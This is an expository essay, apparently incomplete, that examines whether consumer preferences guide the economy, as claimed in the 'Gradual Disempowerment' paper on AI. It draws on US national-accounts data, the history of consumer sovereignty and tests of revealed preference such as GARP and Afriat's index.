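# How far consumer preferences guide the economy, and what changes when algorithms decide

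## The claim that human preferences guide the economy

Firms in a market economy decide what to make without a central plan. They produce what they expect to sell, then adjust to what people buy. Economists use the term *consumer sovereignty* for the idea that consumer demand, rather than the plans of producers or officials, determines what firms make. Whether consumers have this control is an old dispute, which now also concerns artificial intelligence because software makes some of the choices that shoppers and managers used to make.

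"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, claims in section 2.3 that implicit human preferences, revealed by consumer behaviour and guiding productive labour, drive most of the economy. It also claims that people have so far delegated only a little choice to algorithms. These claims serve as a premise in a pessimistic argument. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), warns of an "incremental erosion of human influence" across the systems that make up a society. If human preferences already steer the economy less than the paper claims, then either part of the feared loss has already happened or there was less to lose in the first place.

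They offer two statistics. US consumer spending is near 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year), and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is near 60%. The percentages overlap because they classify the same output in two ways, by who buys it and by who earns the income from it. The spending figure supports the part of the claim about consumers, since most of what the country produces is for households. The labour figure supports the part about work, because an economy that pays most of its income to workers still needs people, and people have views about which jobs they will take. But both figures measure payments, and a further argument is needed to show that those payments reflect what people wanted.

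### From a want to a chain of production

The paper's example is coffee. Someone wants a cup and pays a café for it. The café orders beans and milk, buys an espresso machine and hires a barista because it expects to keep selling cups. Its roaster buys green beans from an importer, the importer books space on a ship, and a farmer decides how many trees to plant and how many pickers to hire. If enough drinkers switched to tea, orders would shrink at each step of the supply chain without anyone in it needing to know why.

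The cup is part of *final demand*, which means purchases for end use. National accountants divide it into household consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. The café's demand for beans and the farmer's demand for pickers are *derived demand*, which exists because someone expects to sell what the beans and the pickers help make. The two categories overlap because accountants count the espresso machine as investment, and therefore as final demand, although the café wants it only to make coffee to sell. Final demand therefore includes more than what households buy, and some of it depends on what households will buy later. A new coffee tree takes several years to bear, so the farmer who plants one has to guess the tastes of future drinkers.

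This example also shows what "implicit" means in the claim. The drinker never states a preference about land use in the highlands of Ethiopia or votes on it, but her coffee purchase, together with millions of others about as small, changes how land and labour are used.

Economists have often compared the market to an election. *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, Desmarais-Tremblay's history of the idea, traces the comparison to the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that in a market "every penny gives a right of vote". Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics later likened market bidding to a continuous election with proportional representation. Markets do respond to purchases as elections respond to votes, but the comparison is poor in almost every other respect. Voters know that they are voting and on what, officials count the ballots,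 and each voter gets one. A buyer gets as many votes as she has pennies, and usually has no idea what she is voting for beyond the product she is buying.

Consumers influence the economy implicitly, through what they buy, so nobody has to collect their preferences. This probably also makes their influence easy to lose without anyone noticing. If software began to place most orders, people would still get their coffee, and there would be no equivalent of a voter turnout figure to show that fewer of them were taking part.

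### Preferences, choices and delegation

A *preference* is a ranking. A person prefers ground coffee to instant if she would take the ground coffee given a free choice between them. Jerome Rothenberg's encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* places preferences between wants and choices. Wants, such as the want to be awake by nine, lead to preferences among goods, and preferences lead to choices in a shop, but only after the shopper has learned something about prices and quality. Either step can go wrong, since she may misjudge which good will serve the want, or know exactly what she prefers and pick up the wrong tin.

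Nobody can observe a person's ranking of options directly, so economists infer it from behaviour. *Revealed preference* is what a person's choices, given prices and income, imply about which options she ranks higher. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p*, when another basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*). She could have bought *y* but chose *x*, so she has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. This inference requires that she could afford either basket. If ground coffee costs £6 and instant costs £4, a shopper with £6 who buys the ground coffee reveals something about how she ranks the two. A shopper with only £4 who buys the instant does not, because she could not have bought the ground coffee.

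*Delegation* means letting another party, human or algorithm, make a choice on one's behalf. It need not go against the person's preferences. Rothenberg gives the example of a patient whose doctor makes every important decision about treatment. The patient hands over these decisions so that the doctor will serve the patient's interests, even though this looks like giving up control. With software, it is hard to say where delegation begins. A coffee grinder carries out a choice its owner has already made, while a subscription service that picks next month's beans makes a choice for her.

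*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) draws the boundary in roughly the same place. It examines when a central theorem of welfare economics still holds with advanced AI. According to the theorem, under stated assumptions, competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This remains true if every AI system is only a tool and the other assumptions hold. On this account, a system is more than a tool if it chooses for a person or affects how her preferences form, so the category includes a recommendation feed even if it never buys anything. Whether "small" is accurate in Kulveit and his co-authors' claim about delegation therefore depends a good deal on what one counts, and neither of their two statistics helps settle that.

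### What Hutt meant by consumers' sovereignty

The idea is much older than the term "consumers' sovereignty". Adam Smith called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production" in 1776. The term spread through *Economists and the Public* (1936), by William Harold Hutt, a London-trained economist who taught in Cape Town. The book's reviewer in *The Economic Journal* wrote that he could not understand what the term meant.

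Hutt defined consumers as sovereign when, as citizens, they have not delegated to political institutions, for authoritarian use, their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". He was worried about people handing their power to the state, and his definition does not cover someone who lets an app choose her coffee. She has given nothing to a political institution, and she can take the choice back by deleting the app, at least while there are other ways to buy coffee.

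Later writers have used the term in two senses. In the *production* sense, consumers control what the economy makes, rather than the people who own the land, factories and other resources. In the *welfare* sense, each consumer is the best judge of what is good for her. A person can accept one claim and reject the other. For example, a doctor may agree that smokers' demand keeps cigarette factories open but deny that cigarettes do smokers any good.

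Hutt cared about production and power. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare, and Desmarais-Tremblay adds that he did not assume people always know what is best for them. Hutt thought that people's surroundings shape their tastes, doubted that persuasive advertising was useful to society, and complained of the "appalling taste of today". He still wanted the economy to follow those tastes, because the alternative was to let someone else overrule them. He was describing an ideal by which to judge economies, not claiming that any actual economy met it.

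In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard points out that Hutt moves between the two. Critics had said that the concept ignored producers, and Hutt replied that a producer who values an activity for its own sake is, to that extent, consuming. On this view, a farmer who keeps an old, low-yielding variety of coffee because he likes growing it is a consumer of his own farm. Rothbard objects that consumers' sovereignty then holds by definition. The useful question is which consumer rules, the buyer with money or the farmer who may decline to sell. Rothbard adds that after making sovereignty a necessary fact, Hutt treats it as an ideal that producers can violate, for instance by restricting output to raise the price.

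The same objection applies to Kulveit et al., who argue that human preferences guide the economy through jobs as well as purchases. Including jobs is reasonable, since people do turn down work they dislike. But if every choice a human makes, in any role, counts as a preference guiding the economy, then the claim cannot be false while humans are still making choices, and no statistic could be evidence for or against it. Testing the claim requires saying what the economy would look like if preferences did not guide it.

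### Three meanings of "guided"

There are at least three ways for that to happen, because "guided by human preferences" can mean any of three things:

- Households are the final buyers. Production ends in goods and services that people pay for and use.
- Humans make the decisions, in shops and also in the firms that stock, price, invest and hire.
- The outcome gives people what they want.

It is natural to assume that the three travel together. A month's supply of coffee for fifty people is enough to separate them.

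Suppose fifty households subscribe to a coffee service. Software picks the beans, favouring whatever the seller needs to clear from the warehouse, and renews the order each month. The customers dislike the coffee and never get round to cancelling. Households are the final buyers here, but after the first click no human decides anything, and people do not get what they want. (One could reply that not cancelling is a decision. It is a thin one, and a defender of the claim would not want to rest much on it.)

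Suppose the fifty people are soldiers in a barracks. A procurement officer compares samples and buys the cheapest tin of coffee with tax money, and the soldiers pour the coffee away. Humans made every decision, but no household bought anything and nobody got a drink they wanted. Now suppose the fifty are patients in a public hospital, where a machine learns from what each patient leaves in the cup and uses this to order and brew the coffee. All fifty like their coffee, although they did not pay for it and no person chose it.

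Milton Friedman classified spending by whose money it is and whom it is spent on. In the barracks, the officer spends other people's money on other people, the combination Friedman trusted least. *Milton Friedman's spending matrix revisited* (2025) extends the scheme to whole economic systems and concludes that spending fits individual preferences less well the further a system moves from laissez-faire. That may well hold as a tendency, but the hospital shows why it is not logically necessary. Rothenberg makes the same point with a planner who finds out what people want through questionnaires or votes and directs resources accordingly, though he concedes that asking people costs considerably more than watching them choose.

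Rothenberg's reverse case is more troubling for anyone who relies on the 70% figure. A central authority uses its own judgment to decide what to produce, puts the output in the shops and sets prices at which everything sells. Consumers choose freely among the goods on the shelves, but their choices have no effect on what the factories make next. Household spending could still be a high share of total spending in that economy. The share measures where the output went, so showing that consumers guide production requires separate evidence that production would have changed had people bought something else.

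Even when production responds to buyers, it may not serve them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls some present-day business "human-antagonistic" and gives addictive products and manipulative social media as examples. People choose these things, and firms respond by making more. Whether people are getting what they want depends on whether one treats their choices as the measure of what they want, as the welfare sense of consumer sovereignty does.

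The same issue determines how much it would matter if humans stopped making the decisions. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) holds that an economy run entirely by AI should provide what people's purchases indicate they want. People would still guide the economy through what they buy, with no human in charge of production at any point. This works only if purchases carry independent information about the people making them, which *Post-AGI Economies* gives a reason to doubt. It treats autonomy as both something a person might value and a condition under which she forms, expresses and delegates her preferences. If software has shaped her taste in coffee, drawn up the shopping list and paid the bill, the purchase is weak evidence of what she wants, however large a share of GDP such purchases make up.

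## How much of output households buy

The figure of about 70% that Kulveit and his co-authors use is household consumption divided by GDP, both taken from the US national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles the accounts, calls household consumption *personal consumption expenditures* (PCE). BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) puts PCE at $20,960.8 billion and GDP at $30,779.0 billion, a share of 68.1%.

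Those are early estimates. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to every quarter from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, including all of 2025. The update came out on 30 September with BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), a release about growth rates rather than the dollar totals for 2025. The February totals are therefore provisional, but only a large revision would move the ratio much. With GDP unchanged, BEA would have to revise consumption by about $308 billion, or 1.5%, to shift the share by one percentage point. Even widely reported revisions are usually much smaller than that. In March BEA (2026) halved its estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025, from an annual rate of 1.4% to 0.7%, which lowered real output in that quarter by less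 than 0.2%.

PCE also includes imports, which statisticians subtract elsewhere when they calculate GDP. A car made in Germany and bought by a family in Ohio is therefore part of the $20,960.8 billion but not part of US output. Households account for 66.1% of everything that people, firms and governments in the US bought for final use ($31,699.8 billion), a total that also includes imports.

### What households choose and pay for themselves

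Personal consumption expenditures (PCE) cover much more than shopping. They include services provided by charities, an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, and hospital care paid for by insurers or the government. Excluding these gives a stricter measure that counts only what households both choose and pay for.

BEA counts as household consumption the value of services that nonprofit institutions, such as charities, churches and private universities, give away or sell below cost. In 2025 these institutions produced services worth $2,318.2 billion and took in $1,710.8 billion from sales, so BEA added the remaining $607.4 billion to household consumption. At a soup kitchen, for example, the organizers choose the food and pay for it with donors' money, so the diners neither choose nor buy the meals counted as household consumption.

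Household spending in GDP includes rent that homeowners don't actually pay. National accountants treat an owner as a landlord who lets her home to herself, and they estimate the rent it would fetch on the market. Otherwise GDP would fall each time a tenant bought the flat she was living in, even though she would get the same shelter from it. This *imputed rent* is the largest part of the $3,801.5 billion that BEA records for housing and utilities, since about two-thirds of American households own their homes. The rest is the rent that tenants pay, plus electricity, gas and water.

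Health care services come to $3,557.4 billion. Patients pay only a small part of this out of pocket. Private insurers, Medicare (the federal programme for older people) and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) each pay much of the rest. When Medicare pays a surgeon, the accountants count the payment in PCE, treating it as income that the government gave the patient and she spent on the operation.

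The table subtracts the three items in turn. The harsh case removes both categories entirely, including tenants' rent and everybody's electricity bills, so its estimate is certainly too low. The middle case assumes that imputed rent makes up 60% of housing and utilities, and that someone other than the patient pays for 90% of health care services. Both percentages are rounded assumptions about the usual proportions and do not come from BEA. Changing either by ten percentage points changes the final share by a little over one point.

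| What is left after each step | Middle case, $bn | Share of GDP | Harsh case, $bn | Share of GDP | Why one might object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All PCE | 20,960.8 | 68.1% | 20,960.8 | 68.1% | |
| Less nonprofits | 20,353.4 | 66.1% | 20,353.4 | 66.1% | Many donors are households, and they chose the charity |
| Less imputed rent | 18,072.5 | 58.7% | 16,551.9 | 53.8% | Owners chose their homes and paid for them |
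| Less health care that others pay for | 14,870.8 | 48.3% | 12,994.5 | 42.2% | Patients have a say in treatment, and many pay premiums |

Households therefore buy between 42% and 68% of output, depending on how much one excludes. Housing and health care account for almost all of the difference, because excluding nonprofits lowers the share by only two points.

Of the three subtractions, I expect most economists to resist imputed rent the most. The owner did choose her home, probably with more care than she gives to anything else she buys, and by living in it she gives up the rent a tenant would have paid her. Imputed rent is also counted in GDP as output as well as in PCE as spending, so anyone who thinks it is fictional should remove it from both. The middle case then rises from 48.3% to 52.2%. PCE already excludes purchases of new houses, which are classed as part of residential investment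 ($1,192.1 billion in 2025), so a critic who removes imputed rent should arguably add some of those purchases back.

The case for removing health care is stronger, because a patient rarely knows the price, and a doctor and an insurer often have more influence than she does over what she gets. Still, she can refuse an operation, and workers pay for employers' insurance indirectly, through lower wages. If anything, the subtraction is too small, because BEA classes medicines as goods, so prescriptions that an insurer pays for stay in every row of the table.

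Keeping imputed rent and removing the other two items gives 55.7%. A defensible figure for what American households choose and pay for is therefore between 48% and 56% of GDP, which is still more than any other group of buyers. Whether it is most of the economy, as Kulveit and his co-authors claim, depends on whether the rent homeowners are treated as paying themselves counts as household spending.

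### Votes, officials and forecasts

The same arithmetic can sort the whole of GDP by who makes the decision to buy.

| Part of GDP in 2025 | $bn | Share | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases households choose and pay for (middle case) | 14,870.8 | 48.3% | Households |
| Imputed rent (assumed) | 2,280.9 | 7.4% | Households, when they bought the home |
| Health care that others pay for (assumed) | 3,201.7 | 10.4% | Patients, doctors, insurers and officials |
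| Nonprofit services | 607.4 | 2.0% | Donors and those who run the institutions |
| Government purchases | 5,275.8 | 17.1% | Voters and officials |
| Business investment and inventories | 4,271.0 | 13.9% | Managers and investors |
| Residential investment | 1,192.1 | 3.9% | Home buyers, builders and landlords |
| Net exports | −920.8 | −3.0% | Buyers abroad, less purchases from abroad |

Government purchases are smaller than government budgets because they leave out pensions and other payments that people spend themselves. US state and local governments, which run the schools and the police, make most of these purchases. They bought $3,308.9 billion of goods and services in 2025, while the federal government bought $1,967.0 billion, more than half of it for defence.

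These purchases also follow human preferences, but through elections and officials' decisions. A voter who wants a better bus service and lower taxes has one vote for both, and it also supports her candidate's views on everything else. An official then decides which buses to buy. A shopper can switch brands next week, while the voter may wait four years and then find that no candidate is promising better buses. However, her vote counts for as much as a rich neighbour's.

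Investment is harder to classify. Much of it is derived demand, like the café's espresso machine, and maintains an existing line of business. One sign of this is the size of depreciation, the accountants' estimate of the capital that wore out or became obsolete. BEA's figures for gross and net output imply that depreciation was $5,064.9 billion in 2025, about 77% of private and public investment. Subtracting it from GDP raises PCE's share of output to 82%. This is probably the best statistical argument for the position of Kulveit and his co-authors, because it treats replacing worn-out machines as a cost of making the things people buy.

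But someone has to decide, before the future customers turn up, whether to replace the machine. Firms also spent $844.4 billion on research and development and $755.9 billion on software. Nobody has yet bought a drug that doesn't exist, so managers base research into it on a forecast of what patients, doctors and insurers will want. If the forecast is wrong, they may not find out for ten years. Customers can refuse the drug, but by then the firm has already done the work.

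A high household share of output also doesn't show that consumers are in charge. Consumption rose from 74% of US GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, according to the yearly series in *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share rose because investment collapsed while people kept buying food, not because households had gained power. By 1941, when the country was arming, it had fallen to 62.7%.

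### The AI building boom

In 2026, by contrast, business investment has been growing faster than consumer spending. In the advance estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and consumer spending at 3.8%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). (An annual rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace.) Investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew at 37.4%, while investment in housing shrank at 3.3%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports higher figures from BEA's November revision, with growth of 4.2% for consumer spending and 21.8% for business equipment of all kinds.

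The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision to investment mainly to new data on software prices, so the revision does not mainly reflect data centres that BEA had missed earlier. Some of these figures are less certain than they look, and they may change again on 23 December.

Households still contribute more to economic growth than firms do. Business investment grew 12.7% and consumption 3.8%, but consumption started from a base about five times as large. Business investment, excluding inventories, was 13.8% of GDP in 2025, so its increase adds roughly 1.8 percentage points to growth in total spending, while the increase in consumption adds about 2.6. The household share of GDP hardly moved, even though this was one of the strongest quarters for business investment in years. In the advance estimate, consumption grew slightly faster than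 GDP, which grew 3.4%. After the revision, consumption grew 4.2% and GDP 4.3%.

Imports explain part of this. If a company buys $1 million of foreign chips for a data centre, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*, reported that imports had cut 1.64 percentage points from growth between April and June, partly because of AI chips and related equipment. (BEA later raised its estimate of growth in that quarter to 2.2%.) The household share of GDP is a poor gauge of the AI boom because much of what data-centre builders buy is imported and does not add to GDP.

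The household share is better measured against private domestic demand, which is consumer spending plus private fixed investment, including imports. Households accounted for 79.4% of it in 2025. In the third quarter, private domestic demand grew 5.8%, while consumption grew 4.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If both grew at those rates for a year, the household share would fall to about 78.2%, ignoring changes in prices. Even at that pace, firms would take decades to overtake households as buyers.

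Who decides matters more here than how much they spend. Demand for data centres derives from the demand for computing that their builders expect over the next several years. Some people and firms already pay for computing, but nobody has yet bought most of what a new data centre will produce. For now, the decision to invest depends on the views of managers and the people who finance them. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that economists warned in November that the investment streak might slow. They cited investors' scrutiny of AI valuations, not a loss of paying customers.

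The same investors also affect consumer spending. According to Khaleej Times, higher-income households accounted for most of the growth in consumer spending after a rising stock market had made them wealthier. Some of the consumption that is supposed to guide investment therefore resulted from investors' expectations of future profits.

### China and the rest of the world

The US is an unusual basis for a claim about "the economy". On the usual national accounts measure, household consumption is roughly 55% of GDP worldwide and roughly 40% in China. If Kulveit and his co-authors had started from the world figure, "most" would have been only narrowly true, even before any deductions.

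Part of the American lead comes from differences in accounting. In Britain the government runs the hospitals, so accountants class most health care as government consumption, while the US counts Medicare's payments as household consumption. Excluding all the American health care that patients do not pay for themselves, using the 90% assumption again, lowers the US share from 68.1% to 57.7%. This overcorrects, because private insurers pay a good part of those bills and other countries count such payments as household consumption. Still, it suggests that the US differs less from other countries than the headline shares imply.

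Chinese households buy a low share of their country's output mainly because China invests around two-fifths of its GDP, more than twice the share that goes to private investment in the United States. China's statisticians have also tended to put a low value on owner-occupied housing, which lowers the consumption figure somewhat. Households save a large part of their income, and banks, many of them state-owned, lend these savings to firms and local governments. Officials and managers then decide whether to spend the money on a railway, a battery plant or a block of flats. The flats that stand empty are a fair example of investment that exceeded what households turned out to want.

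The ratio of the two consumption shares, 40/68, does not measure Chinese consumers' influence relative to that of American consumers. A Chinese phone maker whose phones do not sell goes out of business in much the same way as an American one. Some of China's investment also serves households that its own consumption figure leaves out. A Shenzhen factory that makes toys for children in Ohio depends on those children's tastes, but the national accounts record the toys as Chinese exports and American consumption. This is a good reason to prefer the world figure, in which exports and imports cancel out.

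### What GDP leaves out

All but one of the adjustments so far have made the household share smaller. Counting the largest omission from GDP, unpaid work at home, would make it larger. When someone makes coffee at home, GDP includes the beans and the electricity but not her ten minutes of work, although it would include a barista's ten minutes if she went to a café instead. The same is true of the enormous amount of cooking, cleaning and looking after children or elderly parents that people do without pay.

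Statisticians value this work by counting the hours reported in surveys of how people spend their time and multiplying them by a wage. At a housekeeper's wage, the US total is roughly a quarter of GDP. The total depends heavily on which wage is used. An accountant who spends an hour cooking dinner could have earned far more in that time than a housekeeper does, so valuing the hour at her own wage gives a much higher figure for the same dinner.

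Unpaid work, such as cooking dinner at home, responds to what people want more directly than anything in the national accounts, because the person doing it usually lives with the people it is for, though that person may not have wanted the job. Adding unpaid work worth a quarter of GDP to both household purchases and total output raises the middle case from 48.3% to 58.7%. Whether to add it depends on the claim being tested. Kulveit and his co-authors rely on statistics for the paid economy, and unpaid work doesn't show that shoppers steer firms. It does show that human wants direct a large amount of production outside the market.

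Free digital services, such as search engines, maps and social networks, are harder to measure because GDP values things at their price, which here is zero. Advertisers pay for most of these services, and national accounts treat advertising as a cost of selling other goods, so the money is counted in GDP only as part of the price of advertised products such as shampoo and insurance. Economists have tried to estimate what the services are worth to users by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up, sometimes with real payments to those who agree. The answers have typically been tens of dollars a month for a social network and thousands of dollars a year for search engines.

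If 250 million American adults each valued a service at $500 a year, it would be worth $125 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. At $10,000 each, it would be worth $2.5 trillion, or about 8%. Neither figure is comparable to personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Surveys that ask how much money people would want in exchange for giving up a service measure everything they would lose, while GDP counts only what someone paid. For example, a person might want thousands of dollars to go without running water for a year, but the accounts record only her water bill.

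The missing price may matter more than the missing value in determining who guides production. Someone who stops buying a brand of coffee takes money away from its maker, but someone who tires of a free video site has no payment to withdraw. She can only stop watching. The company receives a record of her clicks and viewing time, which it sells to advertisers.

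## What a purchase reveals about what people want

Purchases, like clicks, show what people did. To infer what they wanted, an economist has to assume that each buyer has a stable ranking of the things she could buy and picks the best she can afford. Part of that assumption can be tested, because no single ranking can explain purchases that contradict one another.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the basic test in 1938. He wanted a theory of demand that relied on what people buy and made no claims about the satisfaction they get from it. Economists now call his test the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have bought basket B instead, she should not buy B on another day when she could have afforded A.

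### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea, and the prices of the two swap overnight.

| | Price of a coffee | Price of a tea | Cost of one coffee and two teas | Cost of two coffees and one tea | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | £5 | £4 | One coffee, two teas |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | £4 | £5 | Two coffees, one tea |

On each day she could have had the other basket and kept £1. If she ranks Monday's basket higher, she bought the wrong one on Tuesday and paid extra for it. If she ranks Tuesday's higher, she made the same mistake on Monday. If she had bought each basket on the other day, she would have got the same drinks for £8 instead of £10. Those choices would not have conflicted, because each time the alternative would have cost £5, more than the £4 she was spending.

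The conflict may have an innocent explanation, such as a guest on Monday who drinks tea. The test assumes that tastes stay the same between purchases, so a conflict does not show whether her tastes changed or she chose badly.

Comparing baskets two at a time can miss some contradictions. A shopper might reveal a preference for ground coffee over instant, instant over tea, and tea over ground coffee, without any two of her purchases contradicting each other. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker, a Dutch economist, ruled out such loops of any length with the *strong axiom*. His version requires a single best basket at any given prices. Most researchers today test a version that allows ties for best. Hal Varian named it the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) in 1982.

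Under the definition in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a shopper who buys basket *xᵗ* at prices *pᵗ* reveals a preference for it over any basket *y* that cost no more (*pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y*), and the preference is strict if *y* cost less. A shopper violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another and the shopper has also revealed a strict preference for the last basket over the first.

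### What Afriat's theorem proves

Someone who always buys the best basket she can afford will satisfy GARP, as long as she would always rather have a little more of something. The condition is needed because a shopper who didn't care what she got could buy anything and it would still count as her best choice. S. N. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every basket a score, for which each purchase has the highest score of any basket the shopper could afford. The function can be continuous and can give a higher score to any basket with more in it.

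The proof turns the question into a set of inequalities. For each purchase *t*, look for a score *uᵗ* and a positive number *λᵗ*, which stands for the value of an extra pound at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

*uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)*.

Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP, and a computer can search for them quickly. In the example, Tuesday's basket would have cost £1 less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so its score can be at most Monday's score minus *λ* for Monday. By the same reasoning, Monday's score can be at most Tuesday's score minus *λ* for Tuesday. Each basket would have to score less than the other, so no such numbers exist.

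For a shopper who buys the £4 basket each day, setting both scores to 0 and both values of *λ* to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's method then gives a utility function for *c* coffees and *t* teas, which is the smaller of *c* + 2*t* − 4 and 2*c* + *t* − 4. She acts as if she were maximising this function, although she has presumably never thought about it.

The theorem shows that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies about a list of purchases at known prices. But satisfying GARP means only that some ranking fits a shopper's purchases, not that the ranking is good for her or even that it is hers. For example, software that spent her budget on whatever took up the most space in the seller's warehouse would also satisfy GARP.

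### Measuring how inconsistent someone is

A shopper fails GARP whether her choices conflict once in two years or every week. Researchers therefore also measure how far choices depart from consistency, most often with Afriat's *efficiency index*, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). To calculate it, they multiply every budget by the same fraction *e*. A purchase then reveals a preference for *xᵗ* over *y* only if *y* would have cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent (*e pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y*). The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the revealed preferences don't conflict.

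In the example, the basket she passed over cost £4 when she spent £5, so the index is 4/5, or 0.8. With any larger fraction, each basket still costs less than the other day's reduced budget, so her choices still conflict. One can read the index as a tolerance for wasted money, here 20% of her spending. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) also mentions a more psychological reading, in which the shopper cannot tell similar baskets apart.

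*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposes a different measure, based on how much money a trader who knew the shopper's habits could make from her. He could buy her Monday basket for £4 at Tuesday's prices and sell it to her for £5 at Monday's, then buy her Tuesday basket for £4 at Monday's prices and sell it to her for £5 at Tuesday's. He would make £2 on the £10 she spends, so her *money pump index* is 20%.

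The two measures agree here only because the example is symmetrical. In other cases, the efficiency index can be close to 1 even when someone has made a fairly expensive mistake. Suppose that on Tuesday coffee had cost £1.67 and tea £1.66. Two coffees and a tea would still have cost £5, and Monday's basket would have cost £4.99. The efficiency index would have been 0.998, because shrinking the budgets by just over 0.2% removes Tuesday's half of the conflict. The money pump index would have been 10.1%, because it also includes the pound she wasted on Monday. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the efficiency index can even be exactly 1 when choices violate GARP, as it would have been here if both drinks had cost £1.67 on Tuesday.

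### Testing people who gamble and people who shop

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman report a large test of consistency in the Netherlands. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that a computer would pick one account at random and that only the points in it would count. The exchange rate between the accounts differed in each round and worked like a price. At the end, the computer chose one round and paid the participant €0.25 for each point earned in it.

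The average efficiency index was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12%, on average, to remove a participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and the average for that group was 0.659. Only 22.8% of the real participants never violated GARP, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, Varian's suggested threshold for being close enough to consistent. The participants clearly weren't choosing at random, but most didn't follow a fixed ranking very closely.

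After adjusting for income, education and several other factors, Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher. Consistent people may make better financial decisions, although a correlation can't establish that.

The researchers treat consistency as necessary for good decisions but not sufficient. A participant who always put every point in the first account would have received a perfect consistency score of 1, even though both accounts were equally likely to pay out and the first was often the worse bargain. To detect such errors, the researchers combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped. The average score for the combined data fell to 0.733.

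Grocery shopping is closer to the behaviour that is supposed to guide production. Echenique and colleagues used checkout records of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households violated GARP at least once. In 395 of these households, at least two periods directly contradicted each other, as in the coffee example. Checking for loops of three and four periods found more contradictions but added only one household to the total.

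Most of the violations were small. The money pump index averaged about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent $213. Coupons alone could explain violations of this size, because the records contained shelf prices and did not show every discount available to shoppers. Once the researchers allowed for errors as large as the typical coupon, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

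This is weaker evidence for rational shopping than it seems. The statistical test seldom rejects rationality, as its designers acknowledge. When they replaced each household's purchases with random ones, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. Someone who divides her money at random still buys less of a good when its price rises, much as a careful shopper would. Real households contradicted themselves far more often than the simulated ones, so in these data passing the test is little evidence that someone is choosing carefully.

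Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistently the same people chose in a supermarket and in an experiment. They analyzed two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and had these customers divide tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds. The average efficiency index, which measures consistency, was almost the same for shopping (0.946) and the experiment (0.941). But a customer's score in one had practically no relation to their score in the other.

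Despite the similar averages, far more customers came close to maximising utility in the experiment (77%) than in the supermarket (23%). Chen and colleagues judged this by shuffling each person's spending shares among the prices she had faced and checking whether her actual choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. Customers' purchases were also less consistent across some seasons, between meal times and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price goods. Some of this inconsistency could reflect changing tastes. If people want more vegetables in spring, as these shoppers apparently did, a test that assumes fixed tastes will count some sensible purchases as contradictions.

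These results are good enough for some purposes. Firms need to know whether customers will buy less when the price rises, and they can find this out without knowing whether each customer has a consistent ranking. The results give qualified support to the claim by Kulveit and his co-authors that consumer behaviour reveals human preferences. Shoppers usually behave as if they have preferences, but these depend a good deal on the setting, which the seller partly controls.

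### Choosing something without wanting it

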